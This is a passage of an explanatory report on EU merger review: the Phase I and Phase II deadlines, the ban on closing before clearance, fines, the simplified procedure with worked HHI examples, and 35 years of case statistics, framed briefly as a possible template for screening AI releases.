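# Two-phase EU merger review, the share of deals sent to in-depth investigation, and what it offers as a model for screening AI releases

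## How the two phases and their deadlines work

The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, examines large mergers and acquisitions before the companies complete them. The legal basis is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), or EU Merger Regulation. Every notified deal (a merger, acquisition or joint venture that companies have formally filed with the Commission) goes through a first review of 25 working days, called Phase I. The Commission can then open an in-depth investigation, called Phase II, for which the law allows 90 to 125 working days. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners whose EU chapter comes from the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, reports that 3% of all notified deals have gone to Phase II.

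Any authority that must look at every case but can study only a few closely has to choose which ones to study. A government that wanted to examine AI models before their release would face the same problem. Whether the EU merger system is a useful pattern for it depends a good deal on when each phase's clock starts, who can stop it, and what happens when time runs out.

### Why some mergers do harm, and which ones companies must notify

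Competition restrains a company because its customers can switch to a rival. Suppose three firms supply cement to a region and two of them merge. Before the merger, if the first firm raised its price, a builder could order from the second. Now one owner gets the sale either way, so it has less reason to keep the price down. The third firm may also raise its price, since fewer of its customers could find a better offer elsewhere.

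According to Chambers, the great majority of the Commission's concerns are of this type, where the merging companies compete in the same market and hold a large share of it. Mergers can also cause harm in other ways. With fewer competitors, firms may find it easier to keep prices high in step without agreeing to do so. A company that buys the maker of a part its rivals need may stop supplying them, or it may sell two products only as a bundle. A merger can also end competition to develop something new. The history *EU merger control from birth to adolescence* quotes the Commission's list of what the law protects consumers against: higher prices, lower quality, lower production and less innovation.

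Most mergers do none of this. Many join companies that never competed, and some cut costs and pass savings on to customers. The Council of the European Union wrote in the Regulation's preamble that corporate reorganisations are welcome so long as they fit with dynamic competition, and that the law's task is to prevent "lasting damage to competition". The review therefore starts from the expectation that a merger will be cleared.

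Companies must notify a deal if it brings a lasting change of control and their turnover is large enough. A change of control covers mergers, takeovers and joint ventures that operate as independent businesses, but not a minority stake that gives no decisive influence. Under the main threshold, the companies' combined worldwide turnover must exceed €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. A second set of thresholds, starting at €2.5 billion worldwide, covers somewhat smaller deals with substantial sales in at least three member states. Neither applies if every company involved makes more than two thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state; the national competition authority normally reviews such deals. The companies' nationality makes no difference.

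These thresholds measure size, which is a poor guide to harm. Two very large companies must notify their merger even if they have no product in common. A dominant company may not have to notify when it buys a promising rival with hardly any sales, although national authorities can refer some smaller deals to the Commission. Many notified deals are therefore harmless, and the low share that reaches Phase II partly reflects this.

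### The ban on closing

Under Article 7, companies may not put a notifiable deal into effect until they have notified it and the Commission has cleared it. The Council of the European Union said this rule was needed for effective control. Once two companies have combined their staff, plants and customer lists, separating them is slow and may fail. If companies close a deal that the Commission then prohibits, the Commission can order them to dissolve it under Article 8(4). Where dissolution cannot restore the earlier situation, the Commission can take other measures to restore it as far as possible. The ban on closing before clearance makes these steps unnecessary in most cases.

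The ban covers the whole deal worldwide, as the European Commission states in its *ICN Merger Notification and Procedures Template* (2021), a set of answers for an international network of competition authorities. Companies therefore cannot close in America and Asia while keeping the European business separate. They can still prepare for the merger. In a 2018 case about the accountants Ernst & Young and KPMG Denmark, the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban applies only to steps that contribute to a lasting change of control. A target that cuts ties with its old network in anticipation of the merger does not breach the ban, even if the step is irreversible.

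The ban has two exceptions. A buyer may acquire shares through a public bid or on the stock market if it notifies the deal without delay and does not vote the shares, except to preserve the value of its investment with the Commission's permission. The Commission may also waive the ban on request. According to Chambers, it does so rarely, in cases where the deal clearly poses no threat and one of the companies, typically the target, would otherwise suffer serious harm such as bankruptcy.

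### Pre-notification and the complete filing

The procedure begins with pre-notification, a period of talks between the companies and the Commission before formal filing. This period has no statutory deadline, and the talks are voluntary. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/914* (2023), which sets out the detailed procedural rules, the Commission should offer companies the chance to discuss the deal informally "and in strict confidence", and nearly all of them accept.

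The companies first ask for a case team. They usually send a briefing paper, then one or more drafts of the notification form, and the officials reply with comments and questions. The standard form, Form CO, covers the deal and its rationale, the companies' structure and sales, the markets in which they meet, and contact details for other firms in those markets. Excluding annexes, it often runs to more than 100 pages and can pass 1,000 in a complex case. When the case team considers the draft complete, it signals that the companies may file. According to Chambers, this process takes perhaps a week or two for a simple deal and "many months" for a complex one.

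Phase I has the same number of days for a deal in one market as for a deal in fifty, so the Commission does as much of the work as it can before the clock starts, which makes pre-notification long. Companies go along because the Commission can reject an incomplete notification, and because a long pre-notification may lower the risk of a Phase II investigation. The statutory periods therefore cover only part of the wait, and a company that counts from the day it signed the contract has to add the pre-notification period to every figure below.

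There is no deadline for filing and no fee. Companies can file once they have a binding agreement, or earlier if they can show a good-faith intention to reach one, for instance with a letter of intent. The ban on closing is enough to make companies file, since they cannot complete a deal without doing so.

### Phase I

Phase I starts on the working day after the Commission receives a complete notification. The Commission publishes the names of the companies and the sectors involved, sends copies of the notification to the national competition authorities within three working days, and normally asks customers and competitors for their views.

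Under Article 10(1), the Commission has 25 working days to decide. This rises to 35 if a member state asks to take over the case or if the companies offer remedies, which are binding changes to the deal, such as the sale of a business, meant to win clearance. The member state must make its request within 15 working days of receiving its copy of the notification. The Council of the European Union said the extra time for remedies was needed to analyse them, test them with other firms in the market and consult the member states.

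The 25 days are a maximum. The simplified procedure is a short form of Phase I for deals judged unlikely to do harm on the basis of market-share thresholds. For these deals, the European Commission undertakes to decide as soon as practicable after day 15, the deadline for member states to claim the case.

Article 6 gives the Commission little freedom in how it ends Phase I. If the deal falls outside the Regulation, the Commission records that finding in a decision. If the deal raises no serious doubts about its compatibility with competition in the EU, the Commission must clear it. The Commission must also clear a deal that did raise serious doubts if the companies' remedies have removed them, and it can then attach conditions that hold the companies to their promises. According to the Regulation's preamble, remedies at this stage suit problems that are easy to identify and cure, and they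 must eliminate the problem entirely. If serious doubts remain, the Commission must open Phase II. It can also pass all or part of a case to the national authority that asked for it.

The Commission cannot block a deal in Phase I, however bad the deal looks. The most it can do is open a longer investigation, Phase II. Some companies withdraw rather than face that prospect. According to Chambers, 2% of notified deals were withdrawn before Phase II began.

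### Phase II

The deadline for the second phase runs from the date of the decision to open proceedings. The Commission explains its reasons in that decision, and the companies reply in writing. The Commission then sends out detailed requests for information, and the companies hand over large volumes of internal documents and data. If the Commission still has doubts, it issues a statement of objections, a formal account of its case against the deal, typically around working day 40. The companies get access to the evidence behind the statement, reply in writing and may ask for an oral hearing. Before the final decision, the Commission must consult an advisory committee of national competition authorities, usually with at least ten working days' notice of the meeting. The Commission may base its decision only on objections that the companies have had the chance to answer.

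For all of this Article 10(3) allows 90 working days. There are two ways to get more.

The first extension is automatic. If the companies offer remedies on or after working day 55, the limit rises from 90 to 105 days. If they offer them earlier, it stays at 90, a distinction the Commission had proposed to encourage early offers. Chambers gives working day 65 as the last day for an offer, so the window for the automatic extension is about two weeks.

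The companies may request the second kind of extension once, within the first 15 working days of Phase II. The Commission may also extend the period at any later point, but only if the companies agree. Together, these extensions may not exceed 20 working days, which raises the maximum from 105 to 125 working days.

The Commission therefore cannot give itself more time just because a case is hard. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2002)711* (2002), which proposed these rules, the Commission wrote that the companies should normally trigger every extension and that it should have no discretion to grant or refuse one. The companies' agreement may not be entirely free in practice, because a company that expects a prohibition at day 90 has an obvious interest in accepting 20 more days.

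Phase II ends in clearance, clearance with remedies, or prohibition, unless the companies abandon the deal first. In this phase, the Commission must prohibit the deal if it would cause a significant impediment to effective competition, and otherwise must clear it. It must clear the deal as soon as the serious doubts are resolved, even if weeks remain before the deadline. The EU courts can review a clearance or a prohibition. If they annul the decision, the Commission examines the deal again in light of current market conditions, and a new Phase I period begins.

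### The timetable in weeks, and what a missed deadline means

The limits convert to weeks at five working days per week, or fewer when an official Commission holiday falls in the week. The table does not account for holidays.

| Stage | Working days | Weeks | What sets this limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I, standard | 25 | 5 | Receipt of a complete notification |
| Phase I, extended | 35 | 7 | A member state requests the case, or the companies offer remedies |
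| Phase II, standard | 90 | 18 | The decision to open proceedings |
| Phase II with later remedies | 105 | 21 | The companies offer remedies on or after working day 55 |
| Phase II with agreed extension | up to 110 | 22 | The companies request or accept up to 20 more days |
| Phase II with both | up to 125 | 25 | Later remedies and an agreed extension |
| Both phases at their longest | 160 | 32 | 35 days plus 125 days |

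If a deal uses every extension, the Commission has until the end of week 32 to decide, a little over seven months after the filing. Suppose the companies file a complete notification on a Friday, so that the clock starts on the Monday of week 1. In week 4 they offer to sell a factory, which moves the end of Phase I from week 5 to week 7. The Commission finds the offer inadequate and opens Phase II on the last day. By the end of week 10 the companies ask for the full 20 extra working days. The Commission sends its statement of objections around week 15. In week 19 the companies offer a larger package of remedies, which adds another 15 working days because they made the offer after working day 55 of Phase II. Without remedies, a referral request or an agreed extension, the Commission would have had to decide on the same deal by week 23, or by week 5 if the deal was harmless and needed no Phase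 II.

The Regulation exceptionally allows the clock to be suspended in either phase, when circumstances for which one of the companies is responsible have forced the Commission to demand information by formal decision or to order an inspection. An ordinary request for information does not stop the clock. A suspension does not count towards the 20-day cap on extensions and can carry a case past week 32.

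If the Commission lets the deadline in either phase pass without a decision, the deal counts as cleared under Article 10(6). The Commission confirmed in 2021, in answer to a question, that companies may close the deal when no decision has come in time.

This clause does much to make the deadlines binding. If deals could not be cleared until the authority acted, officials could stop a deal by doing nothing, and one that could not wait because of its financing or share price would collapse without anyone having found a fault in it. Under the EU rule, the Commission loses its power over the case if it delays too long, and companies can plan around a date. The drawback is that any error caused by an overloaded or disorganised authority is a false clearance, in which a harmful deal goes through because nobody finished examining it.

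The Commission can guard against this default in two ways. A decision to open Phase II counts as a decision in time, so officials who are still unsure on day 25 can gain another 18 weeks if their doubts are serious enough to meet the legal test. They can also ask more questions before the filing, when no deadline applies. The default would probably push work into this pre-notification period, and the length of pre-notification in complex cases is consistent with this, though companies' wish to avoid Phase II would also lengthen it.

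### Fines for closing early and for misleading information

A short review works only if companies wait for clearance and provide accurate information. Under Article 14, the Commission can fine companies for intentional or negligent breaches of either requirement. A company that fails to notify a deal, or closes it before clearance, risks a fine of up to 10% of its aggregate turnover. The maximum for incorrect or misleading information is 1%. If a company withholds information that the Commission has demanded by formal decision, the Commission can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each working day of delay.

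Chambers lists fines the Commission has imposed under these powers. For early closing, it fined the telecoms group Altice €124.5 million over its purchase of PT Portugal, which the Court of Justice reduced to €115.5 million. It also fined Canon €28 million in 2019 over its purchase of Toshiba's medical systems business. A €432 million fine on the gene-sequencing company Illumina in 2023 no longer stands, because the Court ruled that the Commission had lacked jurisdiction over the deal. For incorrect or misleading information, the Commission fined Facebook €110 million in 2017 over its purchase of WhatsApp, General Electric €52 million in 2018, and the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million in 2021. The last two had failed to disclose fully products or capabilities that were still in development, which an outsider with 25 working days is unlikely to discover alone.

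The Commission may also revoke a clearance that rests on incorrect information for which one of the companies is responsible, and then decide again without being bound by the deadlines. It has done this once, in 1999, with the merger of the French drug makers Sanofi and Synthélabo. The companies notified the deal again and received a conditional clearance.

### From the 1989 regulation to the 2004 reform

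EU merger control has had two phases from the start. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Regulation (EEC) No 4064/89* (1989) entered into force in September 1990 and gave the Commission one month for the first phase, or six weeks if a member state asked for the case, and four months for the second. Serious doubts were already the test for opening the second phase. The regulation also provided for clearance by default, in almost the same wording as today's.

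The ban on closing was much weaker. It lasted only three weeks from notification unless the Commission extended it, so companies could close before even the one-month review had ended. Companies had to file within a week of signing. The fine for failing to notify, or for supplying misleading information, was between 1,000 and 50,000 ecus (the ecu was the forerunner of the euro). That was trivial for companies with billions in turnover, although closing during the ban could already bring a fine of 10% of turnover.

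Two of these points changed before the 2004 reform. From March 1998, the ban lasted until clearance, and an offer of remedies in the first phase extended that phase to six weeks (Council of the European Communities, 1998).

In its 2002 memorandum, the European Commission wrote that the deadlines created a "time squeeze" in complex cases. Phase II lasted four months, but normally no more than six weeks were available for investigation, which could be too little for an econometric study. In the second half, the companies' reply to the objections, their reading of the file, the negotiation of remedies and the drafting of the decision tended to overlap. Member states complained that they received documents too late to discuss them properly. Yet hardly anyone wanted to give up fixed limits, and the Commission wrote that speed and predictability were widely regarded as major assets of the system.

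The present Regulation, which has applied since 1 May 2004, kept the time limits but loosened them slightly and converted them all into working days. The standard Phase II barely grew, from four months (roughly 87 working days) to 90 working days, but the reform added the 15 days for later remedies and the 20 by request or agreement. Phase I cases with remedies or a referral request went from six weeks to seven. The reform also dropped the one-week filing deadline, which the Commission had found "neither realistic nor necessary" because companies were eager for clearance anyway. It raised the ceiling on fines for misleading information to 1% of turnover because the old maximum, unchanged for twelve years, was no longer an effective deterrent.

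The Commission had proposed that it be able to lift the ban on closing for whole categories of deals that generally do not raise concerns. It gave venture capital investments as an example of deals that often cannot wait a month. The Council of the European Union adopted only the waiver on individual request, so even a plainly harmless deal has to wait for clearance unless it gets a waiver. The deadlines in the 2026 edition of Chambers are still those of 2004. The current reform, for which the European Commission (2026) published draft Merger Guidelines on 30 April 2026, concerns how officials judge harm and does not change the deadlines.

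## How the Commission sorts deals in the first phase

Before filing, companies normally agree with the case team on which of two forms to use. They use a short form if market shares suggest the deal is harmless, and the Commission usually clears the deal in Phase I with little further inquiry. Otherwise they complete the full Form CO, and officials question customers and rivals before deciding whether they have serious doubts. If the officials do, the companies can still avoid Phase II by offering remedies or withdrawing the filing.

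### The simplified procedure

The Commission introduced the simplified procedure in 2000. It widened the procedure in 2013, raising the main limit on the combined share of companies in the same market from 15% to 20%, and again in September 2023. The current thresholds are in the European Commission's *Comunicazione della Commissione concernente una procedura semplificata* (2023), the Italian version of its notice on the procedure. Some deals qualify by default. For others, the companies may request simplified treatment under a "flexibility clause", and officials decide whether to grant it.

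| How the companies' businesses relate | Qualifies by default | Possible on request |
|---|---|---|
| They sell in the same market | Combined share below 20%, or below 50% if the concentration index rises by less than 150 | Combined share below 25% |
| One operates in a market that supplies the other's | Shares below 30% in both markets; or below 30% in the supplying market, with the buying side taking less than 30% of the input; or below 50% in both, with two further conditions | Shares below 35% in both markets, or below 50% in one and below 10% in every other linked market |
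| They share control of a joint venture with little business in Europe | Turnover and transferred assets there each below €100 million | Each below €150 million |
| They share control of a joint venture with no turnover or assets in Europe | Yes | |
| They have no market in common and no supply link | Yes | |
| One partner takes sole control of a company it already controls jointly | Yes | |

"Europe" in the table means the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

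Market shares depend on how officials define the market, so the companies have to stay below the thresholds under every plausible definition. Suppose two paint makers together sell 12% of all paint in Europe but 60% of the ship paint in Spain. If ship paint in Spain is a plausible market, that one market puts the whole deal into the normal procedure. The Commission still deals quickly with the markets that fall below the thresholds and spends its time on the others.

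*The 2023 Merger Simplification Package*, a Commission policy brief by Sanchez Carrillo, Vanhollebeke and colleagues (2023), describes what companies gain from the simplified procedure. The short form consists mostly of multiple-choice questions and tables. Officials do not carry out a full market investigation, and they usually decide around working day 16. Including pre-notification, a simplified case takes on average over five weeks less than a normal one. Companies with no overlap or supply link, and those setting up a joint venture active only outside Europe, can skip pre-notification and file directly. The Commission expected at least 80% of all notified deals to go through the simplified procedure under the 2023 rules.

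### The concentration index and two examples

The concentration index in the table is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. Officials calculate it by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding up the results, which gives large firms much more weight than small ones. The index is close to zero in a market of many tiny firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm has all the sales.

The simplified procedure uses only the rise in the index that a merger causes, known as the delta. If the merging firms have shares of *a* and *b* per cent, the delta is

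(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*.

The other firms' shares cancel out, so the companies can work out the delta without knowing them.

If five paint makers have market shares of 40%, 30%, 20%, 9% and 1%, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 81 + 1 = 2,982. If the largest firm buys the smallest, their combined share is 41% and the index rises to 3,062. The delta is 80, or 2 × 40 × 1. The combined share is below 50% and the delta is below 150, so the deal qualifies for the simplified procedure even though the market is already concentrated.

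If the largest firm, with 40%, buys the one with 9%, the combined share is 49%, still below 50%. But the delta is 2 × 40 × 9 = 720, nearly five times the limit, so the companies have to use the normal procedure. A firm with 40% of a market can use the simplified procedure only to buy a competitor with less than 1.9%. Two firms with 10% and 9% can use it even though their merger has a delta of 180, because the delta does not matter when the combined share is below 20%.

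For supply links, a deal under the 50% limit qualifies only if the delta is below 150 in both markets and the same company is the smaller one in both. The European Commission explained the second condition with two examples. In the first, a company with 45% of both the supplying and the buying market acquires one with 0.5% of each. Little changes, and the deal qualifies. In the second, a company with 45% of the supplying market and 0.5% of the buying market acquires one with 0.5% of the supplying market and 45% of the buying market. The combined shares and the delta of 45 are the same, but this deal does not qualify because it joins a major supplier to a major customer and could leave rivals without supplies.

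### Safeguards that return a deal to normal review

Market shares mostly record past sales, and a merger can do harm that they do not reveal. The Commission therefore lists circumstances, called safeguards, in which it may use the normal procedure for a deal that meets the thresholds. Sanchez Carrillo and colleagues gave several examples:

- fewer than three competitors with shares above 5% would remain;
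- one of the companies is an important innovator;
- one of them plans to expand into a market where the other is active;
- one of them has only recently entered a market where they compete.

In the paint example, the largest firm's purchase of the smallest leaves three rivals with more than 5% each, so it passes the first of these checks. If the 1% firm had entered the market last year with a better product, the deal could still go back to normal review, because the firm's small share would understate the competition that customers stood to lose. The thresholds also take some account of products not yet on sale, since the Commission treats two companies as competitors if one sells a product and the other is likely to launch a rival product in the short or medium term.

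The list is not exhaustive, and the Commission can still investigate any deal that meets the thresholds. LexBlog (2023), a commentary on the reform, criticised this discretion because companies cannot be sure that a deal within the limits will get simplified treatment. It particularly criticised the safeguard that applies when a buyer holds a minority stake in another company with a "very significant" market share in the target's market or a linked one. The Commission had never used that phrase in its notices or guidelines, and private equity firms often hold many such stakes. The discretion does make the Commission's decisions less predictable, but if it bound itself to fixed thresholds, a company could shape its deal, or its description of the market, to fit just below them.

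The simplified procedure also relies heavily on what the companies report. They propose the market definitions, supply the market shares and tick the boxes for the safeguards, and officials have little outside evidence to check their answers against. Fines for misleading information and the power to revoke a clearance give companies a reason to answer truthfully, but do little about honest mistakes over where a market ends.

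### The normal inquiry

In the normal procedure, officials gather evidence from people with different interests in the outcome. They start with Form CO, which since 2023 has included tables of the products that the merging companies and their competitors are developing, and the stage each product has reached.

The European Commission also requires companies to attach internal documents to the form. These include minutes of board meetings where the deal was discussed, and the studies and presentations that senior managers used to assess it. Where the companies' market shares are large, they must also attach recent reports on competition in those markets. These documents can be more revealing than the form because managers wrote many of them for readers other than the Commission. A company may tell the Commission that it hardly competes with the target, while a presentation to its board lists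 the target as the main threat to its prices.

After the filing, officials send questionnaires to customers and competitors. Global Competition Review's *EU Merger control Overview* describes these requests for information as a standard part of the first phase. Officials typically ask which suppliers customers would turn to if the merged company raised its prices, how often the two companies bid against each other, and how hard it would be for a new supplier to enter the market.

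Customers who answer have a fairly direct interest in low prices, but a small customer may not have studied the market and a large one may not want to offend its supplier. Competitors usually know the market better, but their motives are more mixed. They may keep quiet about a merger that will raise prices, because they may gain from it, and they have reason to complain about one that will let the merged company offer lower prices or better products. A rival's complaint is therefore weak evidence of harm unless the rival explains how the merger would cause it, for example by letting the merged company cut off a part that the rival needs.

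Officials have 25 working days in the first phase, which is seldom enough for a detailed statistical study unless they began it during pre-notification. They mostly have to judge whether, given the evidence, the deal could still plausibly harm competition.

### Serious doubts and the test for prohibition

The test for opening Phase II is whether a deal raises "serious doubts", which the Merger Regulation does not define or express as a probability. The test clearly requires less than proof of harm, since Phase II exists to find out whether harm is likely. It also requires more than a mere possibility of harm, which officials could point to in almost any merger between competitors.

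By contrast, the Commission can prohibit a deal at the end of Phase II only if it concludes that a significant impediment to effective competition is likely. If officials think after 25 days that there is a one-in-three chance of serious harm, they may well have grounds to open Phase II, but they must clear the deal if they still think so at the end of Phase II. This low threshold for opening Phase II means some harmless deals will go through a long investigation. The Commission accepts this so that it does not have to clear deals it has not understood.

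For several years it was unclear how sure the Commission had to be before it prohibited a deal. In 2016 it blocked the owner of the mobile network Three from buying O2, a British competitor. The deal would have cut the number of network operators in the United Kingdom from four to three. CK Telecoms, a subsidiary of Three's owner, challenged the decision. In May 2020 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, annulled it and held that the Commission had to show a "strong probability" of a significant impediment to competition. On 13 July 2023 the higher court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled that this stricter standard did not follow from the Merger Regulation. It overturned the judgment and sent the case back to the General Court.

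The Court of Justice required the Commission to show that a significant impediment is "more likely than not". The law firm White & Case's *EU Court of Justice in CK Telecoms sides with the European Commission's approach to mergers in oligopolistic markets* explains that merger review is a forecast, which cannot meet a higher standard of proof. The Commission still needs a cogent and consistent body of evidence. White & Case expected the ruling to encourage the Commission's increasingly strict enforcement. The competition law blog Chillin'Competition, in *Case‑376/20 P, CK Telecoms* (2023), saw "no revolution" in the ruling because the Court had kept to the principles of Tetra Laval, its earlier leading case on merger evidence. These readings are compatible, since the ruling helped the Commission a good deal compared with the 2020 judgment but changed little from the law before it.

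The judgment concerned prohibition and did not define "serious doubts", but it probably still matters for Phase I. If the "strong probability" standard had survived, companies facing an investigation would have had a better chance of winning, and so less reason to offer remedies in Phase I.

### Remedies and withdrawal

Companies that learn of serious doubts can try to remove them before Phase I ends. The European Commission gives them 20 working days from the filing to offer remedies, and an offer extends Phase I to 35 working days. For example, if the largest paint maker wants to buy the firm with a 9% share, it might offer to sell that firm's paint business in the problem market to an independent buyer. The sale would remove the overlap that caused the doubts.

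A remedy in Phase I has to clearly remove the Commission's doubts about the deal. If customers and rivals find gaps in the offer, the companies can make only limited improvements to it. The sale of a complete business is easier to assess in a few weeks than a promise to supply competitors on fair terms. For the promise, officials would need to work out what terms are fair and how anyone would notice a breach.

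The timetable puts pressure on the companies, which must offer remedies before the Commission has issued any decision explaining its doubts, or wait at least several more months. Some may give up a business that a full investigation would have let them keep. Such false alarms are hard to detect because nobody investigates the original deal. Remedies can also be too weak, in which case the Commission clears a harmful deal.

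Companies can also end the review by withdrawing their filing before the Commission opens Phase II, in which case there is no decision on whether the deal was harmful. Once Phase II has begun, the case can end without a decision only if the companies show that they have abandoned the deal, under Article 6 of the Regulation. Companies that withdraw in Phase I may give up, redesign the deal or file again later with better evidence. A new filing starts a new period of 25 working days.

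Because of these exits, the deals that reach Phase II are not necessarily the most worrying ones filed. A merger with an obvious problem may finish in Phase I if the remedy is also obvious, while one with a less serious but more complicated problem goes on to Phase II. Companies may also withdraw even the most worrying deals before the Commission writes anything about them.

### The Merger Guidelines of December 2026

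On 7 December 2026 the Commission adopted new Merger Guidelines, which explain how it judges whether a deal would harm competition. They replace its 2004 guidelines on mergers between competitors and its 2008 guidelines on other mergers. They apply to deals notified from 1 January 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). The Commission cannot depart from its guidelines without justification; the April draft of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026) cites the CK Telecoms judgment on this point. A company can therefore rely on them when it argues in Phase I that its deal raises no serious doubts.

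The most novel part is the "Innovation Shield", which the Commission intends for harmless deals involving research projects and innovative start-ups. Under the April draft, the Commission would in principle let a deal proceed if the companies do not overlap in the same market or area of research. If they do overlap, their combined market share must be below 40% and at least three independent firms with comparable research projects must remain, according to the law firm Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU's Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*. Houthoff doubted that many deals in concentrated fields such as semiconductors could meet the last condition.

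According to the law firm Skadden's *EC's Draft Merger Guidelines Open New Arguments for Merger Parties* (2026), the draft would not let a company that overlaps with a start-up's research project use the shield if it was the largest firm in the market. Gatekeepers, the big digital platforms that the EU has designated under its Digital Markets Act, could not use it either.

The draft also listed general thresholds below which harm is unlikely. Mondaq's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU* lists them as a combined share below 25%, a combined share below 50% with a delta below 150, an index below 1,000 after the merger, or an index between 1,000 and 2,000 with a delta below 250. The 25% limit is new as a standalone test. It matches the existing limit for companies with overlapping sales to request the simplified procedure, so officials may become more willing to grant it. The thresholds are only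 indicative, and officials can still find harm below them.

Other parts of the reform could send more deals to Phase II. The Commission has for the first time given guidance on "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a developing rival to shut it down. The April draft also had separate sections on lost competition in investment and on deals that entrench a dominant company. Each gives officials another possible ground for serious doubts. The law firm Freshfields (2026), responding to the consultation, warned that the draft could lead the Commission to scrutinise deals that raise no genuine concerns.

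News coverage on the day of adoption was split in the same way. The headline of Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026) presented the reform as a relaxation, while that of The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target "killer acquisitions" and market power threats* (2026) presented it as stricter scrutiny. Both could be right for different deals. Phase I should be easier for a mid-sized drug maker that buys a start-up in a field with many competing projects, but it may be harder for a dominant platform that buys a promising rival. Whether the overall Phase II share rises or falls will depend on the mix of deals that companies file.

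The new Guidelines do not change the deadlines. The Council set those in the Merger Regulation, and the Commission can only give guidance within that framework, as the European Commission's *Review merger guidelines* (2026) explains. The Innovation Shield does not exempt companies from notifying a deal or waiting for clearance. The 2023 thresholds for the simplified procedure remain in force because the Commission set them in a separate notice that the new Guidelines do not replace.

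## What the official counts show

The European Commission publishes a running table of its merger cases by year and type of decision. Between 21 September 1990 and 31 May 2025, companies notified 9,647 deals and the Commission opened Phase II for 304 of them, or 3.2%.

| How Phase I ended | Deals | Share of notified deals |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance without conditions | 8,650 | 89.7% |
| (of these, under the simplified procedure) | (5,325) | (55.2%) |
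| Clearance with remedies | 361 | 3.7% |
| Phase II opened | 304 | 3.2% |
| Withdrawal by the companies | 201 | 2.1% |
| Deal found to be outside the Regulation | 56 | 0.6% |
| Whole case passed to a national authority | 53 | 0.5% |

These outcomes account for all but 22 of the notified deals, roughly the number one would expect to be in Phase I on any given day.

The 3.2% figure understates how often the Commission had concerns about a deal. More deals ended in Phase I with remedies than went on to Phase II, and another 201 were withdrawn. Together the three groups come to 866 deals, or 9% of those notified. That total probably slightly overstates the number of deals that raised concerns, because some companies withdraw for reasons unrelated to competition, such as a collapse in financing, and some withdraw and refile the same deal.

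### The fall since the 1990s

The share of deals sent to Phase II has dropped in every decade. The last two columns of the next table exclude deals the Commission cleared under the simplified procedure.

| Period | Notified | Phase II opened | Phase II share | Notified, less simplified clearances | Phase II as a share of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–99 | 1,197 | 75 | 6.3% | 1,197 | 6.3% |
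| 2000–09 | 3,083 | 116 | 3.8% | 1,599 | 7.3% |
| 2010–19 | 3,321 | 82 | 2.5% | 1,110 | 7.4% |
| 2020–24 | 1,885 | 31 | 1.6% | 385 | 8.1% |

In 2024 the Commission opened Phase II for only 3 of 392 notified deals, or 0.8%, the lowest share of any full year. The highest number of openings was 21, in 2001. Counts this small vary a lot by chance. At the 2020 to 2023 share of 1.9%, there would have been about seven openings in 2024. If each deal independently had a 1.9% chance of going to Phase II, three or fewer openings would still occur about once in fifteen years. The 2024 figure alone is therefore weak evidence of a change in policy, but the fall from 6.3% to 1.6% is far too large to be chance.

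### What happens when the denominator changes

Without the simplified cases, the fall disappears. The Phase II share is the product of two fractions: the proportion of deals that stay outside the simplified procedure, and the proportion of those that go to Phase II. In the 1990s the first was 100%, because the simplified procedure did not yet exist, and the second was 6.3%. In 2020–24 the first was 20% and the second about 8%, which multiply to 1.6%. On this arithmetic, the whole decline comes from the growth of the simplified procedure. (The subtraction is slightly rough, since the Commission clears some deals in the year after their notification.)

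Officials may be less ready to open Phase II than they were thirty years ago. Many of the 1,197 deals of the 1990s would have qualified for the simplified procedure had it existed, but they are still counted in that decade's 6.3% rate. If half would have qualified, the 75 openings would be 12.5% of the remaining 600 or so deals, against 8% in 2020–24. The true figure for the 1990s is unknown because nobody has the market shares needed to sort the old deals properly, but it must be higher than 6.3%.

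The number of Phase II investigations has also fallen, which suggests the decline is real. The Commission opened an average of 11.6 a year in 2000–09, 8.2 in 2010–19 and 6.2 in 2020–24, while notifications rose from 308 a year to 332 and then 377. An influx of harmless filings would lower the percentage of deals investigated but not the number of investigations.

One possible explanation is that companies settle earlier. This fits the figures from the turn of the century quite well. The Commission accepted Phase I remedies only 14 times up to the end of 1997, but 54 times in three years after the rules of March 1998 allowed extra time for them. The explanation fits the recent decline less well, because Phase I remedies have also fallen, from 14.8 a year in 2000–09 to 7.8 a year in 2020–24. Phase I withdrawals rose over the same period, but only from 5.6 to 7 a year. Deals with remedies, withdrawals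 and Phase II openings together made up 13% of notifications in the 1990s and under 6% in 2020–24. The counts don't show whether companies are filing fewer troublesome deals or officials now find fewer deals troublesome.

After the 2023 reform of the simplified procedure, the number of deals left for the normal procedure fell from 85 in 2023 to 41 in 2024, which shows how quickly a rule change can move the denominator. Simplified clearances rose from 271 to 351 over the same period, while notifications rose by only 36. The Commission had expected at least 80% of deals to go through the simplified procedure under the new rules, and 90% did in 2024. The European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026) describes a proportion of approximately 90% as normal "year on year", but it was between 76% and 78% in each of the four years before 2024, according to the Commission's own table.

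*Trends in Merger Investigations and Enforcement at the European Commission*, by the consulting firm Cornerstone Research, addresses the same problem for deals notified from 2010 to 2019, assigning each to the year of its notification. The share of deals outside the simplified procedure fell from 45% to 21% over the decade. Phase II investigations, as a share of those deals, ranged from 4% in 2010 to 13% in 2018, and were 10% in 2019. The share for the whole decade was about 8%, close to the 7.4% in the table above. The annual swings mean little, since 2018 and 2019 differ by only four investigations.

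Cornerstone Research also broke down the figures by industry. In 2015–19, manufacturing accounted for 31% of notifications and 61% of Phase II investigations, while information and communication accounted for 9% of notifications and 18% of investigations. Deals in these two sectors were therefore about twice as likely as average to go to Phase II, and deals in almost any other sector were much less likely than average to do so.

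### How Phase II investigations ended

Half of the Phase II outcomes in the European Commission's table are clearances with remedies. Prohibitions are the rarest outcome, with 33 in nearly 35 years, or one for every 292 notified deals.

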